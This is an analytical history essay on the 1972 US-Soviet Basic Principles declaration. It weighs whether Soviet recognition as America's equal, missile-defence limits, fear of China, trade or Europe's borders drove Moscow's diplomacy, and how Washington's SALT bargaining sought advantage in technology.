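In the eleventh article, the United States and the Soviet Union declare that they claim no "special rights or advantages in world affairs". Yet they made this declaration at a summit that set them apart from other countries. The same statement from Denmark and Portugal would have drawn no attention, because nobody suspected them of seeking such rights. The disclaimer was worth making only because other governments feared a condominium, in which the two powers would manage world affairs together, bypassing other governments.

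Moscow had put the disclaimer in its own draft, along with assurances that better relations would not harm third countries. It evidently wanted the reassurance as well as the summit. In private, however, Kissinger told Brezhnev on 21 April that their countries were the two strongest powers in the world and that no others could take a global view of events. Brezhnev fully agreed, although earlier in the meeting he had objected to a toast in which Nixon paired America with China in similar terms.

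One way to reconcile the disclaimer with the ceremony is to separate rights from duties. The two governments gave up any claim to special rights in the eleventh article and accepted a special responsibility for preventing conflicts in the third. That responsibility is a mark of rank, since few states have one. But the Soviet Union already had a permanent seat on the Security Council, so the third article did not raise its position. The article also mentioned the other permanent members, which placed the two countries in a group of five.

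The sovereign equality of all states gave the Soviet Union even less distinction, since every other state was equal to the United States in the same sense. The first article lists equality among the principles of normal relations, but it could also have appeared in a treaty between almost any two countries with different political systems.

The second article and the signing ceremony gave the Soviet Union recognition particular to it. The article applied equality to the security of two named states. For the ceremony, an American president travelled to Moscow to sign rules of conduct with the Soviet leader, and no third government took part. This part of the recognition was a positional good. If Britain, France and China had been invited to sign, the same text would have been less valuable to Moscow as evidence that it had become Washington's equal.

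Even the order of the names reflected the wish for equality. The Soviet draft puts the Soviet Union first, while the American text of the final version puts the United States first. Diplomats have long let each party come first in its own copy so that neither has to accept second place. While editing the communiqué, Kissinger proposed the title "Joint Soviet-U.S. Communiqué" and then, offering to go "further than that", reversed the order of the two countries.

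### How Moscow read the declaration

Georgi Arbatov's *On Soviet-American Relations* (1973) is the fullest Soviet interpretation from the period. Arbatov directed the institute that studied the United States at the Soviet Academy of Sciences. His article appeared in *Kommunist*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, so although it was not a government statement, it is a good guide to what the leadership wanted party members to believe.

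Arbatov thought the provision on peaceful coexistence was the most important. In Soviet usage, the term meant that states with different social systems would avoid war and could trade and cooperate, while the struggle between capitalism and socialism continued. He wrote that many Americans had until recently dismissed the idea as a communist trick to lull the West, but that it had now become "the main contractual principle" of relations between the world's two largest powers.

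He read the clauses on equality and unilateral advantage together, as a break with the American belief in "military superiority" and "positions of strength". His paraphrase of the security clause, "the equality of the two sides in the field of their security", is close to the formula that had disappeared from the draft, so the American rewording had made little difference to how a well-placed Soviet reader understood the clause. He also read the sentence on unilateral advantage as aimed mainly at Washington, since in his account the United States was the side that had sought superiority.

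Arbatov argued that circumstances had compelled Washington to accept equality, which implied that Moscow owed nothing in return. He wrote that the balance of forces in the world was shifting towards socialism, and that Vietnam, economic trouble and unrest at home had forced American leaders to adapt. He acknowledged that Nixon wanted a foreign success before the 1972 election, but asked why an American politician now sought votes through better relations with Moscow when fifteen years earlier he would have sought them through anti-communism.

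He also did not expect the rivalry to end. He quoted Brezhnev's statement that the class struggle between the two systems would continue in economics, politics and ideology, and that the aim was to keep it from leading to war. Like the drafters, he denied that the two powers had exclusive interests at other countries' expense. Some of this was probably meant for party members who wondered why their leaders had received Nixon while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam. But Brezhnev had taken the same position in private on 21 April, when he told Kissinger that supporting North Vietnam, a socialist country, was an international duty.

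### How Kissinger and Nixon read it

Kissinger wanted the summit to produce a habit of restraint. He told Brezhnev that he hoped to recover the cooperation of Franklin Roosevelt's time, and that broad shared business would remind both governments of what united them when conflicts broke out elsewhere. To him, the declaration's value depended on how each side behaved when its friends were fighting the other's. But Arbatov could regard arming a revolutionary movement as legitimate struggle while Kissinger regarded it as a search for unilateral advantage, and each could cite the declaration for support.

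He also placed less weight on written promises than Arbatov did. "Peace is not a piece of paper but an attitude," he said on 21 April, adding that each leader might consider the other's view "without formal obligation". (Brezhnev had just said that a friendly nod could matter more than anything on paper, although he handed over his draft an hour or so later.)

Two days after that meeting, in his *Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger told his deputy in Washington, Alexander Haig, that the Soviets had so far made all the concessions and "we have made none". He was defending his conduct of the talks, mainly on Vietnam, and may have exaggerated. But he had already assured Brezhnev of complete equality and evidently did not count that as a concession. His later *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* is consistent with this. It ranks the ABM Treaty and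 the missile freeze as the most important results of the summit and adds only that the two sides also published an agreed statement of principles. Kissinger wrote the foreword long after détente had ended, so it is weaker evidence of his views in 1972.

Nixon left less evidence of how he read the individual clauses. He underlined the sentence about concessions on his copy of the message to Haig, but an underline can mean approval or doubt. According to the Office of the Historian, he insisted on linking better relations with Moscow to progress on other issues such as Vietnam and the Middle East. The sentence on unilateral advantage fitted that policy because Washington could cite it when Soviet conduct in one region threatened cooperation in another.

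The Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape 946, Conversation 5 (946-005)* lists the subjects of a White House recording made around the time of Brezhnev's 1973 visit to the United States. It places the Basic Principles beside SALT, restraint and crisis management among the topics for a press briefing Kissinger was about to give. The list does not record what anyone said about them, but it gives some support to the view that the White House was presenting the declaration more as a rule for handling crises than as recognition of Soviet rank.

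### Was it legally binding?

Parts of the declaration look like a treaty. It uses the phrases "the Parties" and "have agreed as follows", and its twelfth article protects the two countries' earlier obligations to other states, which would include their alliances. The United Nations also circulated the text as a Security Council document, which informed the Council's members but did not make the declaration a treaty.

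The declaration has no clauses on ratification, entry into force or duration and, unlike the ABM Treaty, none on withdrawal. It also has no procedure for deciding whether either side has broken it. Many of its verbs describe attitudes or plans, such as "attach major importance", "intend" and "reaffirm their readiness". In the fourth article, the two governments say they intend to widen the "juridical basis" of their relations and to implement the agreements they have concluded, which implies that their legal commitments were in other documents.

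Nixon signed the Basic Principles as president. Brezhnev signed as general secretary of the Communist Party, although Nikolai Podgorny was the Soviet head of state and Alexei Kosygin the head of government. Brezhnev's party title does not settle whether the document was a binding agreement or a political declaration, because he had used the same title three days earlier to sign the ABM Treaty, which was binding.

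Given their form, the Basic Principles are better understood as a political commitment. If one government broke them, the other could complain, retaliate or stop cooperating, but it would have no legal remedy. Arbatov therefore overstated their legal status when he said that they set out "international legal principles".

Kissinger knew that a political commitment of this kind still mattered. During the editing of the communiqué, Gromyko pointed out that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson had always accepted that European borders were inviolable. Kissinger answered that no earlier administration had put this into a joint document with the Soviet Union, and that private statements were different. On equality, he had told Brezhnev in private that the Soviet Union was a complete equal, and then helped produce a more guarded version for the president to sign.

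## How much did recognition, rather than the weapons limits, motivate Moscow?

When Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles, he gave up the phrase "equal security", which his negotiators had used to demand limits on American aircraft in Europe, and accepted a general statement of equality that limited nothing. This exchange suggests that he cared about rank, but he gave up little, because the Soviet delegation had preserved its claim about allied submarines and American bases in a formal statement at the arms talks. He also had several other reasons to want Nixon in Moscow.

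### Five explanations and what they predict

The Soviet leadership had at least five possible reasons to seek agreement with Washington in the early 1970s. For each reason, the table lists the evidence we would expect to find if it had been the main one.

| Explanation | What Moscow wanted | Evidence to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Acknowledgement as America's equal, for its own sake or to strengthen Brezhnev at home | Insistence on words and ceremony, even at some cost in weapons or pride |
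| Missile defence and technology | A limit on American missile defences and a brake on a race that Moscow might lose | Priority for an ABM treaty, with or without a summit |
| China | To keep Washington and Beijing from combining against it | Approaches to Washington that follow American approaches to Beijing |
| Trade | Grain, credits and Western technology | Pressure for economic agreements and savings on weapons |
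| Europe's borders | Acceptance of a divided Germany and of Soviet control in Eastern Europe | Priority for West Germany, and less need of Washington once Bonn had agreed |

A weak economy would have made Brezhnev want both American grain and a foreign success to show the public in place of higher living standards. Evidence of economic trouble therefore supports both explanations and doesn't help distinguish between them.

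The recognition explanation also has two versions. If Brezhnev wanted recognition as an equal in order to strengthen his position at home, he needed Washington to give it publicly. If he wanted it for its own sake, Kissinger's private assurance in April 1972 that the Soviet Union was a complete equal might have mattered nearly as much as the signed text.

### Equality in place of abundance

Cold War historian Sergey Radchenko argues for the domestic version in *The Soviet Cold War Machine*, a ChinaTalk interview about his book *To Run the World*. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union until October 1964, had promised to achieve communism within twenty years. Early successes such as Sputnik made him confident. By 1963, however, the Soviet Union was importing grain and spending its gold reserves.

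Khrushchev's successors knew how badly the economy was doing. Radchenko has read hundreds of pages of discussion about it from 1966 by the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. In 1968 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, warned Brezhnev in a memorandum that the country was losing the Cold War because it invested too little in research and education and its labour productivity was low. Kosygin, the head of government, tried to introduce incentives, but his reforms failed.

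In Radchenko's account, Brezhnev could no longer offer the Soviet people abundance, so he offered them greatness abroad. If the United States recognised the Soviet Union as an equal superpower, Brezhnev could present this to them as his own achievement. He could also present himself as a peacemaker. He often told Nixon that their countries had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the world several times over and therefore shared a responsibility to put it in order.

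Brezhnev had used foreign policy this way before. He came to power unsure of himself in foreign affairs, and the Chinese were accusing Moscow of selling out communist movements around the world. Radchenko interprets the large Soviet aid to North Vietnam partly as Brezhnev's attempt to prove he was fit to lead a communist superpower. Khrushchev, who had no such need, had shown little interest in Vietnam.

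The documents that Radchenko cites in the interview are strong evidence that the leadership was worried about the economy, but weaker evidence that this worry made Brezhnev want American recognition, which Radchenko infers. Arbatov's article in *Kommunist* adds some support for that inference, because in it he told party members that American acceptance of equality was a Soviet success. But Arbatov wrote after the summit, and governments usually advertise whatever they have obtained, even things they did not particularly seek.

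Another difficulty is that the economic disappointment built up over most of the 1960s, so it can explain a lasting desire for recognition but not why Brezhnev pursued a summit with Nixon in 1971 rather than in 1969.

### "Run the world"

Radchenko's title comes from a remark Brezhnev made to Kissinger in the spring of 1973, while they were hunting wild boar outside Moscow with only the interpreter, Viktor Sukhodrev, present. Kissinger later told Nixon that Brezhnev asked for a private talk without notes and said, "you will be our partners, you and we are going to run the world". *You Might Have Missed*, where Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations published the exchange, dates Kissinger's conversation with Nixon to 16 March 1973. That date is probably wrong, because the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* places Kissinger's talks at Zavidovo, the Politburo's hunting preserve,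 on 5 to 8 May.

Radchenko argues that the remark makes no sense in Marxist-Leninist terms but does make sense as part of selling Soviet greatness to the Soviet people. It is better evidence that Brezhnev wanted the partnership itself. He asked for no notes, so he can't have expected to publicise the offer, and a leak would have embarrassed him because he had signed a declaration a year earlier disclaiming special rights in world affairs.

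Concern about China may also have motivated Moscow. Zenko records that in the next part of the conversation, Kissinger quoted Brezhnev as saying that only he and the president could handle things, and that they had to stop China from having a nuclear programme "at all costs". Kissinger told the story because he was beginning to think the Soviet Union wanted to attack China, and he wanted to warn Beijing. Brezhnev returned to the subject with Nixon in California that June, predicting that within ten years the Chinese would have weapons equal to those the Soviet Union had in 1973.

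A Soviet leader who wanted American help against China would have had good reason to flatter his guest with talk of running the world together, but one who enjoyed the idea of a two-power club could easily have said the same thing. Nixon used similar language himself, telling Brezhnev in June 1973 that they headed the two most powerful nations and could change the world if they worked together (Office of the Historian, *Conversation Between President Nixon and Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*).

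Brezhnev's words also reached Nixon a year after the summit, through an interpreter and Kissinger's memory. By then Brezhnev had already received the recognition and may have come to value it more. The remark shows what he hoped in 1973 to make of the relationship, but it is only indirect evidence of why he sought recognition in 1971 and 1972.

### The push for a treaty on missile defences alone

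Soviet conduct in the arms talks is harder to explain by a wish for recognition. In August 1970 the United States reportedly proposed equal ceilings, which would have recorded the two countries' numerical equality almost two years before the Moscow summit, but the Soviet delegation did not accept the offer.

The principle of equal security can explain that refusal, so the refusal is compatible with a concern for rank. But it still shows that Soviet officials would not give up their military claims in return for an equal number in a treaty.

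Moscow first wanted a separate agreement on missile defences. Harold Hinton gives the military background in *The Trend toward Soviet-American Détente*, a chapter of *Three and a Half Powers*. In 1968 the Soviet defence around Moscow was apparently not very effective, while the United States was starting a "thin" missile defence, supposedly against China, which it could later expand to protect its ICBMs against a Soviet attack. The United States was also ahead in anti-submarine warfare.

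A large American missile defence would have threatened the parity that the Soviet missile programme had achieved. If it could stop most of the missiles that survived an American first strike, the Soviet Union would no longer have had an effective deterrent, even though Nixon had signed a statement recognising equality. The ABM Treaty prevented this and spared Moscow a competition in missile defence technology that the Americans might have won.

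The May 1971 compromise, which put an ABM treaty first, came two months before Nixon announced his trip to China, so the trip cannot explain the Soviet interest in limiting missile defences. Trade and the German question also do not explain why Moscow chose this subject over others. Recognition may have been an added benefit, because the treaty gave both countries identical allowances, but a government that mainly wanted identical allowances had no need to insist on limiting missile defences.

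Moscow made one concession on weapons shortly before the summit. According to Hinton, it had insisted on keeping submarine missiles out of the agreement, but during Kissinger's visit in April 1972 it agreed to include them. Moscow may have done this to secure Nixon's visit, but it gave up little, because the ceiling that followed was high enough for the Soviet submarine fleet to keep growing.

The Soviet Union also continued to improve its missiles during the negotiations. Nixon's 1971 foreign policy report, reproduced by the University of Groningen, noted that the deployment of land-based launchers appeared to have slowed, perhaps because Soviet leaders had decided, as the Americans had, that they had enough. Meanwhile, Soviet engineers were producing new versions of the SS-11 and testing multiple warheads. The slower deployment is consistent with a government satisfied with rough parity,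 but the new warheads suggest that it did not trust parity to last or that it hoped to do better.

Van Cleave thought that many in Washington had misunderstood the Soviet approach altogether. In the US Senate hearings *International Negotiation*, he described the American approach to the talks as "primarily analytical and technical" and the Soviet approach as "primarily political". He meant that the Soviet Union treated the talks as a contest in which one side's gain was the other's loss, not that it wanted to be honoured.

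American intelligence agencies later described a similar mixture of aims. According to the Office of the Historian's *The Soviet Perspective on SALT* (1977), they believed Soviet leaders wanted to secure the strategic gains of the previous decade and, if possible, enlarge them. They also expected those leaders to use the negotiations to influence the political climate and slow American arms programmes. Détente was in decline by 1977, so this assessment may exaggerate how competitive Soviet aims were in 1972. But slowing American programmes was also the most likely purpose of the early push for an ABM treaty.

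### China and the timing of the summit

Soviet leaders had worried about an American opening to China for years before it came. According to a CIA study of Sino-Soviet relations, they took particular notice in 1966 when Vice President Hubert Humphrey appealed for better relations with Beijing and used the slogan "containment without isolation". Until then they could count on permanent hostility between the United States and China.

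The danger became more pressing in March 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. Radchenko told ChinaTalk that the Soviets then hinted at a pre-emptive nuclear strike on China, and that each government feared the other would invade. He also said that Brezhnev loathed the Chinese, a feeling that drew on nineteenth-century Russian writing about Asia and on reports from the Soviet embassy in Beijing. During the Cultural Revolution, Red Guards had besieged the embassy and put up a scaffold to hang the ambassador.

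Radchenko's chronology also suggests that Brezhnev had not been seeking American recognition in particular for long. Brezhnev began improving relations with Western Europe in the mid-1960s, first with President Charles de Gaulle of France, then with his successor Georges Pompidou and with Willy Brandt, who became West German chancellor in 1969. He spoke badly of Nixon at the time. In Radchenko's account, he changed his mind when Kissinger visited Beijing in July 1971 and Washington announced that Nixon would follow. Brezhnev decided that the president must also come to Moscow, and became deeply committed to the summit.

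Hinton dates the Soviet reaction a little earlier. In October 1970 the Romanian leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, brought a message from Beijing to the United States. In January 1971 Brezhnev and Nixon began secret contacts to revive the deadlocked arms talks, and in February Brezhnev secretly offered China a non-aggression pact, which Beijing rejected. On 5 October 1971 Washington announced a second Kissinger trip to Beijing. The announcement that Nixon would visit Moscow the following May came a week later. Hinton concludes that Moscow's overriding reason for cooperating was its wish not to be left out while China and the United States drew together.

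The order of events is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nixon influenced it. Hinton himself says that Nixon was in no hurry to improve relations with Moscow, partly because he wanted to approach China first. An American plan to visit Beijing before Moscow would have produced much the same order even if Brezhnev had been willing all along. The non-aggression offer is stronger evidence, since Brezhnev made it on his own initiative. It suggests that he was trying to reduce the danger from China wherever he could, in Beijing as well as in Washington.

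Brezhnev's complaint about Nixon's toast in Shanghai is harder to classify. In February 1972 Nixon had paired America with China in terms that Brezhnev evidently thought belonged to America and the Soviet Union, and Brezhnev complained about it to Kissinger that April. The toast involved no troop movements or promises of weapons to China, and a leader who feared only a hostile alliance would have had more serious things to raise. The complaint therefore suggests that he minded China taking the Soviet Union's place beside the United States, but he might also have heard in the toast a hint of a private bargain between Washington and Beijing.

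The opening to China threatened both the Soviet Union's status and its security. If America's acknowledgement was valuable partly because few states received it, Nixon's visit to Beijing made it less exclusive and gave China the honour first. A Moscow summit would correct this and show that Washington had not chosen China as a partner against the Soviet Union. Brezhnev would have wanted a summit for either reason, so we cannot tell from his eagerness after July 1971 which mattered more to him.

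The draft of the Basic Principles provides slightly better evidence. Brezhnev asked for a declaration on US-Soviet relations, although a successful visit with a few practical agreements might have been enough if he had wanted only to prevent an alignment between Washington and Beijing. Nixon had issued a joint communiqué with the Chinese two months earlier, and Brezhnev may have wanted something to match it. In that case he would still have been concerned with Soviet standing, but in response to China.

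### Why Moscow kept the summit after the mining of Haiphong

On 8 May 1972, two weeks before he was due in Moscow, Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong, the North Vietnamese port through which Soviet ships delivered supplies. The Johnson administration had considered this too risky. According to Hinton, Nixon wanted Moscow to be more helpful over Vietnam and hoped a show of resolve would give him leverage at the summit. *Puppet as Prince* quotes Nixon's own later explanation that he could not have dealt with the Soviets on a basis of equal respect if Soviet tanks had been rolling through the city of Hue while he was in Moscow.

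The mining shocked the Soviet leadership. Pyotr Shelest, the party boss of Ukraine and a member of the Politburo, argued for cancelling or at least postponing the summit, but his colleagues outvoted him. Shortly before the summit, Kissinger reported to Nixon in a memorandum, *Moscow Politics and Brezhnev's Position* (1972), that Brezhnev had called a special session of the full Central Committee. Shelest, reputedly the chief critic of Brezhnev's Western policies, had been made one of several deputy premiers, and Kissinger doubted that he would keep his post in Ukraine.

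The decision to receive Nixon shows that the Soviet leadership valued the summit highly. North Vietnam was a socialist ally at war, and the Soviet Union risked looking weak to other communist governments, above all China, by hosting him. If Radchenko is right, Brezhnev had supported Hanoi in 1965 partly to establish himself as a communist leader. By 1972 he was willing to lose face among communists to host an American president.

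If recognition was the motive, Brezhnev kept the summit because he had come to care more about standing with Washington than about standing in the communist movement. But fear of China would also explain the decision. Had Moscow cancelled, Nixon would have visited Beijing and not Moscow, which Brezhnev had been trying to prevent since the previous summer. A Soviet leader who wanted the ABM Treaty or American credits would also have accepted the insult, because both depended on the meeting. The decision is therefore evidence that the summit was important to Moscow, but it does little to show what Moscow wanted from it.

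The timing of West German ratification allows a partial test of the European explanation. The Soviet Union and West Germany signed a treaty in August 1970, but the West German parliament did not ratify it until May 1972. Hinton argues that a crisis with Washington would have put ratification at risk, which gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to stay calm in the days after the mining. But Kissinger's memorandum shows that the treaty had passed before Nixon met Brezhnev, and Moscow still went ahead with the summit. The test is not decisive, because a late cancellation would also have harmed Soviet interests in Europe, but ratification cannot have been the only reason.

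### Trade and Europe's borders

Hinton ranks economic need as the second most important reason for Soviet cooperation at the summit, after fear of a US-Chinese alignment. By late 1970 the Soviet economy was suffering, partly from the effort to achieve strategic parity, and Moscow became more interested in trade and foreign technology. That December, strikes and unrest among Polish workers brought down Poland's party leader, a warning of what economic discontent could do to a communist government.

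He also mentions the poor Soviet harvest of 1972. The harvest came in after the May summit, so it can't account for decisions made that month, although officials may already have expected a bad year. It better explains Soviet interest in American grain in the following months.

Trade explains the Soviet Union's general turn to the West better than it explains the results of the Moscow summit. The Soviet Union could buy technology from Western Europe and Japan as well as from the United States, and the summit's agreement on expanding trade was largely one of principle. If saving money had been the main purpose, Moscow would have had reason to seek deeper cuts in its own programmes, but the limits it obtained let it continue building submarines and developing new warheads. A government chiefly interested in credits would have had little use for a clause on equality, except perhaps as assurance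 that Washington would not attach humiliating conditions to those credits.

Moscow's wish to settle Europe's borders was older. From 1967 it proposed a vaguely defined arrangement for European security, which Hinton thinks was meant mainly to stabilise East Germany as a separate state and to replace American influence on the continent with Soviet influence. Asking other governments to accept a territorial settlement was different from asking them to accept the Soviet Union as America's equal. But the two aims were related, because acceptance of its sphere in Eastern Europe would also have marked the Soviet Union as a great power.

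West Germany gave Moscow much of what it wanted in Europe in the 1970 treaty, when Brandt's government accepted Germany's territorial losses of 1945. Moscow still wanted an American signature, and even after the West German vote Gromyko tried to put the "inviolability" of borders into the summit communiqué. Kissinger refused to include the word, and the summit went ahead anyway. The European motive therefore helps explain why Moscow wanted good relations with Washington in general, but it does little to explain the ABM Treaty or the clauses on equality.

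### What American intelligence agencies thought

In mid-1969, the American intelligence agencies jointly judged in Special National Intelligence Estimate 11-9-69 (Office of the Historian, *Current Soviet Attitudes Toward the US*, 1969) that Soviet leaders saw China as their most pressing international problem and were beginning to adjust their other policies accordingly. Moscow now directed its strongest and most emotional language at China and was becoming more willing to discuss specific issues with Washington. The analysts wrote, two years before Kissinger went to Beijing, that Moscow feared the United States might someday work with China against Soviet interests.

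On arms control, the agencies emphasised cost and technology. Keeping pace with the United States would keep spending high and squeeze the civilian economy, and Soviet leaders could not be sure of matching American technology. Giving up the race seemed even less likely, since it would waste past investment and bring back what the agencies called the "political perils of strategic inferiority". The agencies doubted that Soviet leaders would accept an agreement unless they concluded that superiority was out of reach and that stabilising the competition was in the national interest. They did not expect all the leaders to agree on either point.

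The phrase about political perils is the closest the estimate comes to citing recognition of rank as a motive. The agencies said Moscow was as anxious as ever for recognition of the status quo in Europe, but they meant borders and spheres of influence. They described the Soviet Union as an ambitious power acting more like a world power than like the centre of a revolution.

The estimate's origin may explain some of its emphasis. The Defense Intelligence Agency had requested it for the American commander in the Pacific, who naturally had questions about China, Korea and Vietnam. But the agencies repeated the point about China in their discussion of arms control, where his interests were less likely to have influenced them.

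They were also uncertain whether Moscow would be satisfied with parity. In June 1969 Grose's *Soviet Nuclear Intentions*, a newspaper report on another secret assessment, described a consensus that the Soviet Union was not seeking the ability to strike first but was probably aiming for more than parity in missiles. Supporters of arms control in the administration disagreed. Before the talks opened, Time's *Arms Control Another Missile Gap* reported their belief that Moscow wanted only parity, so that it would not have to negotiate from weakness. Arbatov's public statements gave this view some support. It makes security and recognition hard to separate as motives, since a government that refuses to negotiate from weakness may be protecting its interests, its dignity or both.

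The White House asked for a fuller answer the following year. The request is in *Request to CIA for Estimate on Soviet SALT Position* (Sonnenfeldt, 1970), a memorandum of 21 January with a letter for Kissinger to sign. Kissinger asked, among other things, what the Soviets would regard as "a reasonably satisfactory strategic relationship" with the United States, whether they thought the talks could produce one, and which internal, external and military factors would affect their tactics. The agencies completed the estimate, SNIE 11-16-70, on 19 February. According to an Office of the Historian index, its subjects included accidental and unauthorised attacks, a danger that both governments had reason to reduce regardless of their relative status.

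Kissinger asked what balance of forces Moscow would accept, but did not ask directly how much it would value an American statement of equality. Analysts who are not asked about recognition may not report on it, so its small place in the 1969 estimate is only weak evidence that it was unimportant.

American intelligence officers also sometimes hedged towards the most plausible worst case, because underestimating a threat could be disastrous. Raymond Garthoff, who served with the American delegation at the talks and later wrote a history of détente, discusses this in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Such a bias would have led the officers to look harder for a Soviet plan to gain superiority than for a Soviet wish to be treated with respect.

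### Brezhnev, the generals and the Foreign Ministry

Soviet leaders and institutions did not all want the same thing. The evidence that recognition was a motive is mostly about Brezhnev. He handed Kissinger the draft declaration, objected to the Shanghai toast and proposed running the world together. He also had the most to gain personally. In May 1972 Kissinger told Nixon that Brezhnev would be the dominant Soviet participant in their meetings and almost certainly saw them as a further boost to his position.

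This supports the domestic version of the recognition explanation, but Radchenko has the Soviet public in mind, whereas Kissinger was thinking of the Politburo and the Central Committee. Their members could remove a leader, as they had removed Khrushchev. A summit with the American president would have helped Brezhnev against rivals such as Kosygin and critics such as Shelest even if ordinary citizens had not cared. Kissinger thought Brezhnev was stronger than ever, though still not a free agent.

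The military seems to have supported the agreements for reasons other than recognition. Kissinger reported that Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister and a friend of Brezhnev's, had spoken at the Central Committee session, and that an intercepted communication suggested Brezhnev had used him to justify military policies that included SALT. If so, Brezhnev needed a soldier to vouch for the agreements, and members of the committee must have had doubts about their military value. Grechko could make a good case for the agreements on military grounds alone, because they kept the Soviet monopoly on modern heavy missiles, left room for more submarines and let testing of multiple warheads continue.

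Soviet diplomats fought over the terms that would matter in later negotiations. Semenov's statements on allied submarines and Gromyko's wording on European borders were attempts to secure specific obligations. Brezhnev had less patience for this and accepted a vaguer sentence on security than his own draft contained.

The division was not complete, since Brezhnev also raised the American air bases with Kissinger, and a diplomat may care about his country's standing as much as a party leader does. But it helps explain why the Soviet record looks inconsistent. The delegation refused equal ceilings in 1970 because those ceilings left out the aircraft, yet Brezhnev signed a general promise of equality two years later, when the aircraft were still unlimited.

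### How much recognition explains

Recognition was one of Moscow's motives, and for Brezhnev personally it was probably a major one. It is the best explanation for the declaration, which he proposed himself and which gave the Soviet Union no weapons, money or territory. But fear of American technology, not a desire for recognition, explains why Moscow wanted an ABM treaty so early and so persistently. Recognition also does not explain why Brezhnev turned to Nixon in 1971, after years of cultivating the Europeans. The American opening to China is a more convincing cause of that shift.

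If Nixon had offered the ABM Treaty and a visit to Moscow without any statement of equality, the Soviet leadership would probably have accepted, though with some resentment. A statement of equality without limits on missile defences would have appealed much less to the men who had paid for the missile programme. The evidence does not show whether recognition or fear of China mattered more to Brezhnev, because an American president's visit to the Kremlin helped with both.

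## Did Washington mean it, and what did the concession cost?

In April 1972 Kissinger assured Brezhnev that the United States was approaching the Soviet Union as a complete equal. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter of a biography of Paul Nitze, quotes Nixon at a White House meeting on the arms talks two years earlier: "We can't let the world know we are #2." Nitze, who represented the Pentagon at the talks, agreed. Nixon could refuse second place and still accept equality, but he also told the meeting that the United States was the strongest nation in the world, which is harder to reconcile with Kissinger's assurance. He accepted parity largely because he could not get the money to pursue superiority.

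### Bargaining from weakness

By 1969 the Vietnam War had turned many members of Congress against new strategic weapons. The Senate approved Nixon's missile defence system, Safeguard, by a single vote that August. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the vote showed how hard it would be to match the Soviet build-up if Moscow refused an agreement. According to the historian James Cameron, Nixon privately shared many of his conservative critics' doubts about SALT I but thought it was the best deal available. A few weeks before the summit, he wondered whether Americans "give a damn anymore" and said that no president could risk New York to save Bonn. After the summit, he told Congress that the agreements had made both countries safer.

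Maurer, another historian of the talks, argues that Nixon, Kissinger and Defence Secretary Laird did more than make the best of a bad position, using the negotiations to steer nuclear competition towards areas where the United States was ahead. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a later article by Cameron, adopts Maurer's division of American officials into two camps. "Cooperative" arms controllers, such as Gerard Smith and Secretary of State Rogers, wanted to limit any weapon that endangered mutual deterrence. "Competitive" ones, such as Laird, wanted to preserve American leads in technology.

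The 1972 agreements suited the competitive camp in most respects. They froze the number of launchers, where the Soviet Union was gaining, and did not limit MIRVs, missile accuracy or submarine technology. The administration also kept developing the Trident submarine missile, the B-1 bomber and a new land-based missile, the MX, partly to win the Pentagon's approval for the agreements.

In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), the political scientist Brendan Green offers a theory of why this made sense. He describes SALT as a "notionally cooperative endeavor" and argues that mutual deterrence was more delicate than it looked, because new technology could make either side doubt whether enough of its weapons would survive an attack in ten years' time. A government could benefit from creating that doubt even if it never gained the ability to win a nuclear war. Its rival would spend money protecting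 its forces and might avoid crises, and the government's own allies would feel safer. Green expects each government to choose the kind of race it is best at. The United States was good at advanced technology, while the Soviet Union could devote more of its economy to building in quantity, so Washington had reason to cap numbers and compete in quality.

A cap on launchers can even help the country with better warheads. Suppose each side has 1,000 missile silos and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one. With one warhead on each missile, a country that fired its whole force could destroy 500 silos. With three on each, it could destroy all 1,000 using 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Under a freeze, the other side could not respond by building more silos.

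Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues' *Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021), a debate between Green and four reviewers, includes two striking pieces of evidence for an American advantage. A former intelligence official told Green that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every deployed Soviet missile submarine "on a signal". In 1976 State Department officials estimated that, once the MX missile was in service, an American first strike in the mid-1980s could destroy nearly 90 percent of Soviet strategic warheads. The first claim comes from an anonymous source speaking decades later, and the second depended on a missile that the United States had not yet built, so they are better evidence of what American officials hoped for than of what their forces could have done in 1972.

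Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* extends the argument to the next round of talks, which produced the START I treaty of 1991. By 1980, according to American estimates, the Soviet Union kept 75 percent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs, most in fixed silos. The United States kept only 24 percent on ICBMs and half on submarines, which were much harder to find. The Reagan and Bush administrations called heavy Soviet ICBMs destabilising and pressed for cuts in them, while calling accurate new American missiles and missile defences stabilising. Moscow wanted limits on advanced offensive and defensive weapons. START I largely followed the American definition of stability. If Cameron is right, the United States kept seeking an advantage in the name of stability long after Nixon's difficulties with Congress.

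### Was the aim stability?

The older view of SALT goes back to *Strategy and Arms Control*, a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They argued that the most dangerous situation was when each side would gain by striking first, because either might attack for fear that the other was about to. Arms control should therefore protect each side's ability to retaliate by limiting both missile defences and weapons that could destroy the other's forces. The ABM Treaty closely matched this recommendation. According to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited*, administration spokesmen in 1972 believed the agreements reflected a shared understanding that restraint benefited both countries.

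The failure to limit MIRVs is harder to explain on this view. MIRVs made a first strike against silos more feasible, so a government that wanted stability should have tried hard to ban them. By 1985 Schelling himself was complaining that arms control had gone "off the tracks" by counting weapons and neglecting technology.

The political scientist Charles Glaser, one of Green's reviewers, attributes part of that failure to the American military. The Senate was unlikely to approve a treaty that the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed, and Smith wrote in his memoir that leaders in both capitals would have had to overrule their generals to control MIRVs. Glaser also notes that the officials Green quotes rarely calculated how many Soviet weapons would survive an American attack, which they should have wanted to know if they had been pursuing a real nuclear advantage.

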